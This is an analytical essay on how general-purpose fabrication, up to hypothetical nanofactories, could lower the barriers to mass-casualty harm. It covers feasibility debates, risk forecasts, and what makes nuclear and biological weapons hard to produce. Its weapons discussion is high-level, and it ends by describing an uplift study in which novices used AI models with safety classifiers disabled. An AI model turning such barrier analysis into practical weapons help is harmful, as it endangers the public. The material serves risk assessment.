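# How General-Purpose Fabrication Would Change Catastrophic Threat Models

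## What is general-purpose fabrication, and what does a threat model contain?

General-purpose fabrication means using the same machine to make a very wide range of products by changing the design file. Most manufacturing plants, such as steelworks and chip plants, would have to be rebuilt to make a different kind of product. Desktop 3D printers, machines that print DNA and robotic laboratories are already partial exceptions. The most extreme proposal is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), in which nanoscale machinery would build products with atomic precision by guiding reactive molecules into place. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible.

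General-purpose fabrication matters to catastrophic risk because some of the world's safety depends on certain things being hard to make. An atomic bomb, for example, takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough to make one, and concludes that humanity was lucky it was harder. If he is right, a machine that makes many kinds of production easy could remove some of that protection, and how much would depend on what the machine can do.

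### Five measures of generality

The obvious measure is the range of products a machine can make. The range of feedstocks also matters because if a machine runs on common materials, no specialist supplier can block its use by refusing a sale. Precision is the size of the smallest detail the machine can control. Operator skill is what the operator still has to know once the design file exists. Some machines might also be able to make copies of themselves, and how fast they do it matters a great deal. The placings below are rough, and nobody yet has a complete version of the machines in the bottom two rows.

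| Machine | Range of products | Feedstocks | Precision | Operator skill | Copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printer | Solid shapes, usually in one or a few materials | Filament, resin or metal powder | Around a tenth of a millimetre on common desktop models | Low for a plastic part from a finished file, higher for metal | A few brackets and housings, no motors or chips |
| Benchtop DNA synthesiser | Short strands of DNA | Purified chemicals from specialist suppliers | One DNA letter at a time, with some errors | Low to run, high to turn the DNA into something that works | None |
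| Robotic lab | Whatever its instruments can mix, grow or test | Reagents, cells, disposable plastics | As good as its instruments | Lower as software plans more of the work; repairs still need specialists | None |
| Robot factory | In principle, most of what people could make with the same tools | Metals, plastics, bought-in parts | As good as industrial machine tools | Few operators, many engineers to set it up | Possible, if robots also make the motors and chips |
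| Nanofactory | More than modern industry can make, on its proponents' account | Simple molecules of common elements | About 0.1 nanometres | Unknown, perhaps very low | Complete and fast, on its proponents' account |

The nanofactory row is based on the claims of Eric Drexler, the engineer most closely associated with APM, as set out in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Drexler envisages a machine of desktop size or larger that takes in molecules made of elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon and assembles objects from data files. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) puts the precision at about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and the time to assemble a one-kilogram object at under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. These figures are theoretical. IBM researchers have used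 a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell out the company's name in individual atoms, but that was a flat pattern made one atom at a time, and nobody has assembled a one-kilogram object in this way.

A high score on one measure does little to predict the others. A DNA synthesiser makes only one kind of molecule, but it sets the order of the building blocks one by one, which no 3D printer can do with plastic. More precise methods also tend to produce less material. Jayapurna, in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis*, contrasts chemical processes, which make tonnes of material full of random defects, with the lithography used to print computer chips, which controls details under 100 nanometres but only on small flat surfaces and at great expense. Generality is also a poor guide to danger, because a narrow machine whose few products include something that can reproduce inside a living cell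 may deserve more worry than a broad one that prints brackets.

The entries in the operator-skill column depend on which design files are available, because a design file moves skill from the person at the machine to whoever wrote the file. With a good file to download, the operator may need to know very little. Without one, a nanofactory would be useless. Ivan Jayapurna, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, regards this transfer of skill as a large part of the benefit. In *Manufacturing Abundance Opportunity Space*, he looks forward to a world where "anyone, anywhere can assemble almost anything" and assembly instructions travel as software. In a threat model, the same capability is a risk, because "anyone" includes people who want to cause harm.

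Self-copying differs in kind from the other measures because it determines how many machines there are rather than what each one can do. Let T be the doubling time, the time a production system needs to make a second system of equal capacity. After a time t, capacity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). *Nanosystems* gives a doubling time of under 10,000 seconds. At 10,000 seconds, capacity doubles 8.64 times in a day, turning one nanofactory into about 400. With a doubling time of one year, capacity grows by about 0.2 per cent in a day. The formula assumes that energy, feedstock and floor space keep pace, but with short doubling times they would soon fail to.

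### Practical and technical universality

People often call machines of this sort "universal", which can mean at least two things. Jayapurna's *Universal Fabricator*, an early draft of the thesis for an ARIA programme, separates them. A "technically universal" machine could produce the whole range of stable atomic arrangements, which Jayapurna equates with APM. A "practically universal" machine would only have to supply a material for almost any job. This is a much weaker requirement, since many different structures can do the same job.

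Jayapurna's candidates for the practical kind are hierarchical nanocomposites. These materials, such as bone, get their useful properties from internal structure at several scales, from nanometres to centimetres. The structure has to be orderly but not perfect. His examples include synthetic wood, magnets without rare-earth metals, catalysts without platinum and building coverings that adapt to heat. As evidence that a small set of ingredients can produce such varied materials, he argues that living things use building blocks supplied by the ocean to perform all 11 of the material functions he counts as essential to today's economy (structural, magnetic, optical, catalytic and so on).

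This is fair evidence about materials but weaker evidence about finished products, since many organisms make something as tough as bone but none makes a jet engine. The programme has chosen optical fibres, separation membranes and magnets as its targets. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* page gives it a budget of £50m and 11 funded teams. The minimum goals in ARIA's *Universal Fabricators Call for proposals* (2026) include control over details a million times smaller than the whole object, such as 10 nanometres in a piece one centimetre across. That is still a hundred times coarser than Drexler's figure for APM.

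For most threats, practical universality matters most. An attacker needs an object that works and seldom cares how its atoms are arranged, so a machine that falls far short of APM could still remove a barrier. The exceptions are harms that depend on one exact substance. A virus depends on its particular genome, so a material with similar bulk properties can't replace it. A nuclear bomb needs particular isotopes, and rearranging atoms can't turn carbon into uranium.

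Even APM could not build everything. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that APM does not include the idea of a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. He coined the phrase, which appears in a section heading of his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), but according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, it appears neither in that book's running text nor anywhere in *Nanosystems*. *Engines of Creation* also states that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

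In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler contrasted assemblers with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He never claimed that assemblers were universal in that sense, and he meant *Nanosystems* to defend a smaller range of inputs and applications than *Engines of Creation* had. Readers had some reason to think he was promising more, because the earlier book also refers to building "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". The narrower claim is still enormous, because it covers everything modern industry makes and more.

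### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who could cause a harm and why, what steps they would take, what resources they would use, and what barriers they would face. It also estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

In one threat model for forged banknotes, the actor is an office clerk and the motive is money. To succeed, the clerk must engrave a plate, find convincing paper and get the notes past a cashier. The effect is a loss to a few shops, and the probability is low because very few clerks can engrave. If the office then buys a colour photocopier, the clerk no longer needs to engrave a plate, but convincing paper is still as hard to find and the cashier still holds the notes up to the light.

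The clerk has to get past every barrier, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one, P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where each chance assumes that the clerk has passed the barriers before it. If each chance is one in ten, the clerk succeeds one time in a thousand, and a copier that makes the plate unnecessary raises that to one in a hundred. This increase is the copier's uplift, the amount a tool adds to an actor's chance of causing harm over what was already available. If the clerk's brother is an engraver and the first chance was already nine in ten, the same copier adds almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but the danger of a real machine also depends on the barriers that remain and on what the actor could already do, so inspecting the machine alone will not reveal it. A cheap tool may also change how many people try, and the expected number of successes is the number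 of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one works.

The actor in a catastrophic threat model may be an individual, a small group, a state or an AI system. The usual barriers are design, materials, equipment, skill, scale, delivery and secrecy. Several measures of generality correspond fairly directly to these barriers: a wide product range replaces specialist equipment, common feedstocks make materials easier to obtain, and self-copying provides scale. The machine affects delivery and secrecy only through what it makes and how small it is. It does not directly affect motive, although cheap production can give a state new reasons to attack.

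### Many hands, strong incentives and accident

One threshold for how bad an effect must be is Bostrom's "civilizational devastation", which he defines as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. This threshold is well short of extinction but far above the toll of the Second World War, which killed about 3 per cent of the people then alive. Bostrom set it there because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to far more surveillance and global government. It is too high for other purposes. A single use of a machine that let one person kill a million people would not meet the definition, though few people would hesitate to call the result a catastrophe.

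Bostrom's estimates of likelihood assume a world in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. States in this world have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose it. Global governance is also limited, and cannot reliably solve coordination problems that involve vital national security interests. Individuals and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. This description does not fit an AI system with its own goals well, because it assumes that the range of motives is "recognizably human".

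A vulnerability, in Bostrom's sense, therefore depends on both a technology and the state of the world. It can appear when someone discovers an easy method of causing devastation and disappear when protection becomes affordable. He hypothesizes more broadly that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. He considers this an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

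A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks the world might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive. It would qualify if the same five people could spend that year making a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, because one success anywhere would be enough. Fabrication machines affect this type of vulnerability mainly by removing the need for some skills, equipment and materials.

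In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have ordinary incentives to do so, even without unusual malice. Bostrom gives the example of a Cold War in which neither side could protect its missiles from a surprise attack, so each had reason to fire first out of fear of the other. He adds that an automated manufacturing technology might make conquest profitable again by making physical resources more valuable. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a much more severe global warming.

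Type-0 covers accidents in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its discovery leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. Bostrom's example of a risk escaping notice is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because the designers had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. If rivals know of a risk but press on because each fears that the other will get there first, the case is Type-2a, however accidental the final disaster looks. A state that rushed a self-copying production system into service against its own engineers' warnings, for fear of a competitor, would therefore be a Type-2a case. It would have needed an agreement with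 its rival rather than better calculations, because its engineers had already warned it of the risk.

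## How close are such machines, and how have researchers rated the risk?

Nobody has worked out how to build a self-copying nanofactory, but some weaker fabrication machines exist and others are in development. Most published ratings of the risk concern the nanofactory, and they draw on a small group of people who disagree about whether it is possible.

### From molecules to finished objects

A nanofactory would control where and in what order molecules react, rather than letting them drift through a liquid and react wherever they meet, as in ordinary chemistry. In the design that Drexler described to Open Philanthropy, arrays of nanoscale devices would bind reactive molecules, and tiny motors and gearboxes would carry them to the product. Each device would hold its molecule against a chosen spot on the product until it bonded, then let go and collect another.

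In working papers for a nanotechnology roadmap, the Foresight Institute (2007), which promotes the technology, set out what each step needs. The product must have a site where the molecule can bind, something must bring the right molecule there, and the site must stay clear of other molecules in the meantime. A vacuum would help keep the site clear because it contains few stray molecules. The machinery would also need very stiff parts, since heat makes everything at this scale jiggle and a floppy arm would miss its target.

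The first parts would be nanometres across. Larger machines would join them into bigger parts, and so on up to objects of everyday size. A nanofactory would probably copy itself by making several pieces that fit together into a second nanofactory.

The *Nanosystems* target is to assemble a one-kilogram object, or double the factory's own capacity, in under 10,000 seconds. To meet it, each device would perform more than a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so at one atom per operation, some 5 × 10^15 devices would have to work at once. If each device were 100 nanometres wide, all of them would fit into about five cubic centimetres. Power, cooling and transport would take up much more room, but these figures don't rule out a desktop machine.

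Errors are a more serious problem. If each operation goes wrong with probability p, a part that takes n operations is flawless with probability (1 − p)^n. For a part of a million atoms, an error rate of one in a million leaves 37 per cent of parts flawless, while a rate of one in 100,000 leaves only about one part in 22,000 flawless. A working nanofactory would therefore need extremely reliable chemistry, designs that tolerate errors, or a way to find and discard bad parts.

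### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In 2001, and later in an exchange of letters with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley argued that no machine could build things by placing atoms one by one. He said the "fingers" needed to control a reaction would be too fat to fit around it, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His devices would guide whole reactive molecules into contact, much as enzymes do, and the molecules would then bond through ordinary chemistry. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make most of the products Drexler had promised.

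Drexler has since called the idea of "literally building 'atom by atom'" a "technically inaccurate popularization" of his proposal. This is a fair answer to the objection about fingers, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a set of molecular tools that works quickly, with few errors and on many materials. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2014 and 2015 suggested that the letters had settled the matter.

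Two of those interviewees were physicists with more specific doubts. Richard Jones, then at Sheffield, agreed with Drexler that the most promising start was "soft" machinery made of biological molecules. He could not see how anyone would get from there to the hard, dry machinery of *Nanosystems*, but he found no technical ground for ruling it out. Philip Moriarty of Nottingham was more enthusiastic about the "hard" route, which uses microscope tips to move atoms, but he expected it to work for only a limited range of materials and doubted it would scale up to large objects. Drexler also claims only a limited range of materials, so the two may disagree less about materials than they seem to, but the doubt about scale remains. Even so, the interviewees generally thought some form of APM was possible in principle.

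The official reviews are less informative than their reputation suggests. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, mostly covered other subjects, such as the health effects of nanoparticles. It reported finding no peer-reviewed evidence that molecular manufacturing machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy, only two of its pages dealt with such machines, and they relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper that Drexler had co-written and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The criticism also seemed to be aimed at the free-moving assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, so it may not apply to a nanofactory.

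A US National Research Council committee looked at the question more closely in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a review that Congress had requested. The committee judged that self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place unaided because their shapes fit, was feasible for making materials and devices. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the yield of good products drops towards zero as the number of parts grows. Complex products would need machinery that steers the process. To make large objects cheaply, that machinery would have to combine a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency.

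The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it wasn't confident that they predicted what real systems would achieve, and it recommended funding experiments. That judgement still seems about right. The lack of a published refutation is only weak evidence in Drexler's favour, because a chemist who privately concludes that the scheme is hopeless has little reason to spend a year proving it.

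### What a ribosome proves

Supporters of APM often point to the ribosome, a molecular machine found in every living cell. It reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies, producing a protein with every atom in its proper place, apart from occasional errors. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, treat the ribosome as proof of principle that atomically precise machines can build atomically precise products from instructions.

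Drexler's proposal goes far beyond this. A ribosome uses about 20 kinds of building block and can only string them into a chain, which then has to fold into shape. The building blocks reach it by drifting through water. In bacteria it adds about 20 of them a second, 50,000 times slower than the *Nanosystems* target for a single device. A ribosome also doesn't copy itself. As the National Research Council points out, other ribosomes make its proteins, and separate machinery makes its RNA.

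Whole cells do copy themselves, and some bacteria double in about ten minutes, well under Drexler's 10,000 seconds. His doubling time is therefore the least unusual of his figures. But no known natural system copies itself that fast and can also make a laptop.

In 2022, Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed a way to separate these claims into grades. The weakest, which he called core APM, covers any system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. The ribosome meets this definition, so core APM is possible.

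Complex atomically precise manufacturing (APM) uses very stiff parts, works in a vacuum and performs many operations a second. Larger and larger machines assemble its products until the products are a metre or more across. Both the machines and the products need only be mostly atomically precise. Snodin put the chance that this is feasible at about 50 per cent.

Consequential APM is complex APM that is cheap and fast enough to change the world. It makes a wide range of very high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery makes at least a kilogram of product every three days. This minimum rate is about 26 times slower than Drexler's target. Snodin gave consequential APM a 10 to 50 per cent chance of being feasible if complex APM is, which works out at 5 to 25 per cent overall.

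Snodin's most quoted figure, a 20 to 70 per cent chance of feasibility, is for what he called "advanced nanotechnology". He meant any technology based on nanoscale machinery with roughly the manufacturing power of consequential APM, whether or not it uses stiff parts in a vacuum. A threat model needs this broader category because the danger comes from what the machine can make. But quoting the figure as the chance that Drexler's own design would work overstates Snodin's confidence by a factor of about three.

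### The hardware in late 2026

The hard route to APM begins with the scanning probe microscope, whose sharp tip can push or pluck a single atom. Researchers have gone well beyond IBM's atomic lettering. The National Research Council describes a method that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, leaving gaps where further reactions can occur. In 2004, scientists linked to Australia's quantum computing project used this method to place single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. Umbrello and Baum cite 2017 work that automated the removal of single hydrogen atoms.

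All of this work is slow and done on flat surfaces, using probes that weigh a tenth of a gram to move atoms that weigh about 10^-23 grams each. In 2022, Snodin thought that atom-moving had not improved very much since IBM's demonstration in 1989, and that the field had come perhaps 10 per cent of the way to APM in 35 years. He guessed that reasonably well-directed work was receiving $10 million to $100 million a year. Most of that was going to the probe route, which he didn't consider the most promising.

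On the soft route, researchers already use DNA strands that fold themselves into designed shapes, a technique called DNA origami. As a next step, Drexler proposes a printer that works in liquid. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometre and strip protective chemical groups from chosen sites on a surface, so that molecules drifting past could bind there. The printer would be too soft to position small molecules accurately, so it would be used to build better tools. According to Snodin, as of 2022 nobody had demonstrated positional assembly with protein structures, which might be the first step.

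Protein design has advanced quickly, and ARIA's Universal Fabricators programme aims to use it for manufacturing. ARIA calls the main obstacle the "Protein Assembly Problem". Engineers can predict how a protein will fold and can design proteins that have never existed in nature, but they can't yet direct trillions of proteins, and the ions around them, to organise themselves into a material that a person can see and hold. The programme's 11 teams are trying to develop programmable instructions for this. They then have to make a material that outperforms what industry can mass-produce, using a process robust enough to scale up.

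Industry can't yet mass-produce any of the programme's three targets, which are hollow-core optical fibres, magnets without rare-earth elements, and membranes with precisely sized pores. The teams first want to use the membranes to extract lithium from brine. In late 2026 ARIA was still recruiting partners to measure what the teams produce and suppliers of rigs to test the membranes. Applications were open until January 2027.

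In an early draft of the programme thesis, Jayapurna aims to produce, within five years, at least one material that beats the one it replaces by a factor of more than 100. Jayapurna puts the expected success rate at about 1 per cent and does not expect full-scale production in that time. In mid-2026 ARIA described the aim as using proteins to produce a "functionally universal range of materials", but by the end of the year it had narrowed this to "advanced inorganic and composite materials". Even complete success would produce better fibres, filters and magnets, which somebody would still have to build into finished devices. The programme is therefore a long way from a machine that turns a design file into a weapon.

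Self-driving labs instead automate experiments. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results determine what the software tries next. ARIA's *AI Scientist* programme is spending £6m over nine months to test whether AI systems can plan and run experiments in the real world. Its projects range from Alzheimer's treatments to quantum dots for displays. These labs can shorten the search for a new material or drug, but they make only samples, and their instruments limit what they can do.

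General-purpose robots need the least new science, because they could use the tools and factories that people use now. Several companies are testing humanoid robots in factories and warehouses. The capability that matters most for catastrophic risk is a factory whose robots make all the motors, bearings and chips for more robots. That is much harder to reach, and no company has shown it.

### Forecasts from 2022

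Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040 at 4 to 5 per cent. The figure has two parts. He gave 1 to 2 per cent to its arriving without transformative AI coming first, where transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The remaining 3 per cent is for nanotechnology that follows transformative AI, and he showed the sum:

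16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (it arrives between the AI and 2040) ≈ 3%

He stressed that these were unstable guesses, according to a profile of the problem by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. One reader who replied to him thought even 1 to 2 per cent was astonishingly high and put the chance below one in 10,000. The reader knew of no active research programme that could produce such machines by 2040, and thought simulations were too slow and inaccurate to provide a shortcut.

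Other guesses vary just as widely. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson reported a guess of 100 to 300 years for something similar. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy before its 2015 review that a dangerous or transformative form of APM might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. That decade has passed, but neither the investment nor the agreement materialised, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether they were right.

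The most outdated part of Snodin's calculation is the 16 per cent chance of transformative AI. AI has improved greatly since 2022, and many people would now choose a much higher number. Raising it to 50 per cent, with the other two factors unchanged, would raise the 3 per cent to 10 per cent. The 40 per cent should probably rise too, because if transformative AI arrives early there is more time left before 2040. The 1 to 2 per cent should fall, since it covers only the years before such AI exists. The 50 per cent for feasibility, which the final estimate can't exceed, stays the same because better AI can't make such machines possible if the laws of chemistry don't allow them.

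Faster AI also weakens the common argument that there is no need to worry yet because warning signs would come first. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought a sudden jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project. Snodin also expected years of obvious warning signs, but he named AI that greatly speeds up research as one of the main ways he could be wrong. If the most likely route to such machines now has AI doing much of the development, the warning may be short.

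### How researchers have ranked the risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an early informal poll of participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
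| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey of people at a conference on global catastrophe, nanotech weapons tied with superintelligent AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Respondents thought the weapons were ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotech accident. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and expected biases to have affected the rest. The respondents were also probably more worried about global catastrophe than most people.

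The nanotech figures depend heavily on whether the technology will exist at all. Snodin guessed that advanced nanotechnology has a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being feasible and, if feasible, is as likely to arrive after 2110 as before. This implies at most a 10 to 35 per cent chance that it arrives by 2100. Even at 35 per cent, nanotech weapons would have to kill a million people by 2100 in most of the futures that contain the technology to match the conference participants' 25 per cent estimate. The participants must have been more confident than Snodin that the technology would arrive, or else very pessimistic about what people would do with it.

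Open Philanthropy's 2015 review did not put numbers on the risk. It concluded that APM would probably make new weapons substantially easier to develop and would allow quick, cheap production at scale from a very small manufacturing base. It also concluded that APM did not yet pose a significant risk, and that policy research might have little effect until scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible. The review was intentionally brief, relied mainly on conversations with five people, and gave most space to Drexler's views. Its writer, Nick Beckstead, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford.

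To judge whether APM would be good or bad for society overall, Umbrello and Baum treated its value as the sum of its effects on separate sectors. They expected modest gains from material wealth, because extra goods matter less to people who are already rich. They expected very large gains for the environment, from cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They thought space travel would benefit greatly but considered it less urgent. They couldn't tell whether the effect on surveillance would be good or bad. They expected the effect on AI to be harmful, because faster computers could leave people less time to make an advanced system safe.

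Their military assessment combines two large, opposing effects. Cheap precision weapons might persuade states to give up nuclear arms, but small groups might gain the means to do global harm. They tentatively expected the benefit to be larger, because few groups want global destruction and better surveillance might catch those that do. They excluded grey goo as too unlikely to affect the total. The total was positive, mostly because of environmental effects, but they warned that further study could easily reverse it.

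Two of the largest terms in that sum look smaller now. In 2018 Umbrello and Baum wrote that solar power was still uncompetitive with fossil fuels in most of the world, but Jayapurna's thesis takes cheap solar power as its starting point. And if transformative AI arrives before APM, as now seems more likely, APM can't hasten its arrival. The remaining effects are mostly military. APM could help nuclear disarmament but also enable violence by small groups, and Umbrello and Baum thought these two effects might cancel out. Even if APM were good for the world on balance, it could still give a few people the means to wreck it.

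80,000 Hours rates the problem "Sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. Its case for working on APM is that the stakes may be existential and that, by Snodin's estimate, only about one full-time researcher was working on APM strategy in 2022. Its case against is that the technology may be impossible, that work now may be too early to have any effect, and that raising interest in APM could speed up its development. 80,000 Hours also considers nuclear weapons and transformative AI more likely to pose an existential threat, and it sees more concrete ways to reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics than the risk from APM.

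These assessments are less independent than they look. The 80,000 Hours profile draws mainly on Snodin and Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy relies heavily on Drexler's writing, as do Umbrello and Baum. Their broad agreement that APM is uncertain, potentially grave and not urgent is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from three separate teams.

Attention to the subject has also fallen. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named "nanotech systems and machine intelligence" together as the radically transforming technologies to worry about. MichaelA observed in an August 2020 forum post that nanotechnology had been among the most discussed existential risks until around 2010 and much less so afterwards, with little public explanation of the change. One likely reason is slow progress in the laboratory. Another is that AI began to produce results and drew people away, including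 Drexler, whose later work at Oxford focused on it. Neither is evidence that a nanofactory would be safe. A commenter replied to the post in late 2021 that nanotechnology still came up often in debates about AI risk, now mainly as a tool that an AI system might use.

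## What makes mass-casualty weapons hard to produce today?

The main obstacle to making a nuclear bomb is getting a few kilograms of rare material. For a biological weapon, it has been the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Chemical weapons are easier to make, but killing very large numbers of people with them requires a large amount of the agent and a way to spread it. The table shows how the seven barriers of a threat model currently apply to each weapon.

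| Barrier | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Principles public, engineering details secret | Much of the science public | Old and well documented |
| Materials | Very scarce: the main barrier | Small samples, with controls on the most dangerous | Mostly industrial chemicals, some under control |
| Equipment | Specialised, expensive, conspicuous | Mostly the same as in civilian laboratories | Mostly the same as in the chemical industry |
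| Hands-on skill | Years to acquire | The main barrier, and different for each organism | Lower for trained chemists |
| Scale | Kilograms for each bomb | Low if the agent spreads between people, otherwise high | High: a main barrier |
| Delivery | Routine for a state, hard for a small group | Often underestimated | Hard over a large area: a main barrier |
| Secrecy | Large plants and traceable purchases | Easier, because the work looks civilian | Harder as quantities grow |

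### The fissile-material barrier

The basic principles of an atomic bomb have been public for decades, but the material remains very hard to get. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, and a bomb needs a far higher share of uranium-235, a rarer and slightly lighter form of the element. Plutonium, the alternative, barely exists in nature, so states make it in reactors.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, compared nuclear and biological weapons on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argued that both material and knowledge are barriers to making nuclear weapons. The technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium is expensive and specialised, and it leaves signs that outsiders can detect. On knowledge, she cited mid-1990s research in which American weapons scientists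 estimated that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist.

In 2019, Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and noted that no other kind of group is believed ever to have had one. Lack of motive is part of the reason. According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*, dozens of technically capable countries have considered building nuclear weapons, but very few have done so. John F. Kennedy thought that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964, yet only five had tested a bomb by the end of that year. A shortage of fissile material can't explain why a country that already runs enrichment plants hasn't built a bomb, but it explains much more about why terrorists, who have no such industry, haven't.

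A fabricator could not make fissile material by rearranging atoms, because chemical reactions do not change the nucleus. Its ordinary chemistry also would not separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, because the two form bonds in almost exactly the same way.

The danger is that general-purpose fabrication could build the equipment for enriching uranium. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate isotopes by their slight difference in weight. Open Philanthropy listed making centrifuges much easier to produce among the most worrying military uses of atomically precise manufacturing (APM). It offered this as a guess, based on unpublished conversations, but the reasoning seems sound. Export controls work partly by monitoring sales of specialised parts, and analysts already fear that 3D printers could weaken this monitoring. If a state could make every part at home from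 common feedstocks, no supplier could refuse or report a sale.

That state would still need uranium, electricity, time and people who could run the plant and turn its product into a weapon. A fabricator could make fissile material cheaper and its production harder to notice, but it would not make a bomb as easy to build as the one Bostrom imagines, made from a battery, metal and glass. States would probably gain more than small groups, since they can more easily get the uranium and the specialists. Guarding existing stocks would matter as much as it does now, because a thief who took enriched material would not have to produce it.

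### Skill that instructions don't carry

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material, and most of the equipment for making them has civilian uses and is sold openly. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this has misled policymakers. They learned from nuclear weapons to ask who can get the material and the technology, and since almost anyone can get what biological weapons require, they concluded that these weapons must be easy to make.

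She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes, and she concluded that the main barrier was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing the work and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may say that cells look happy without being able to explain how she can tell.

Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists and had weapons scientists from another facility train them. The virologists still needed about five years to learn the work. The Americans, who had no such teachers, told Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. Expertise with one organism also helped little with another, so a team that switched organisms after failing mostly had to start again. By her count, only the Soviet Union and the United States ever succeeded in developing biological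 weapons, and their success was limited.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* concludes that bioweapons programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Scholars who discussed the book in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* praised its interviews in particular. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, similarly found that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough.

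The order of the answers makes those interviews more convincing. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make such a weapon, they first said it would be easy. They changed their minds only after she had asked them to go through every stage. People who wanted to make their own expertise look rare would have said it was hard from the start.

However, this evidence is old: the American programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s. Laboratory work has since become easier in many ways. Both programmes were also trying to supply armies, which want weapons that store well and behave predictably, so their timetables may overstate how long a less demanding group would need.

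*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about beginners. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the ordinary internet or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They received no protocols and no training except in safety.

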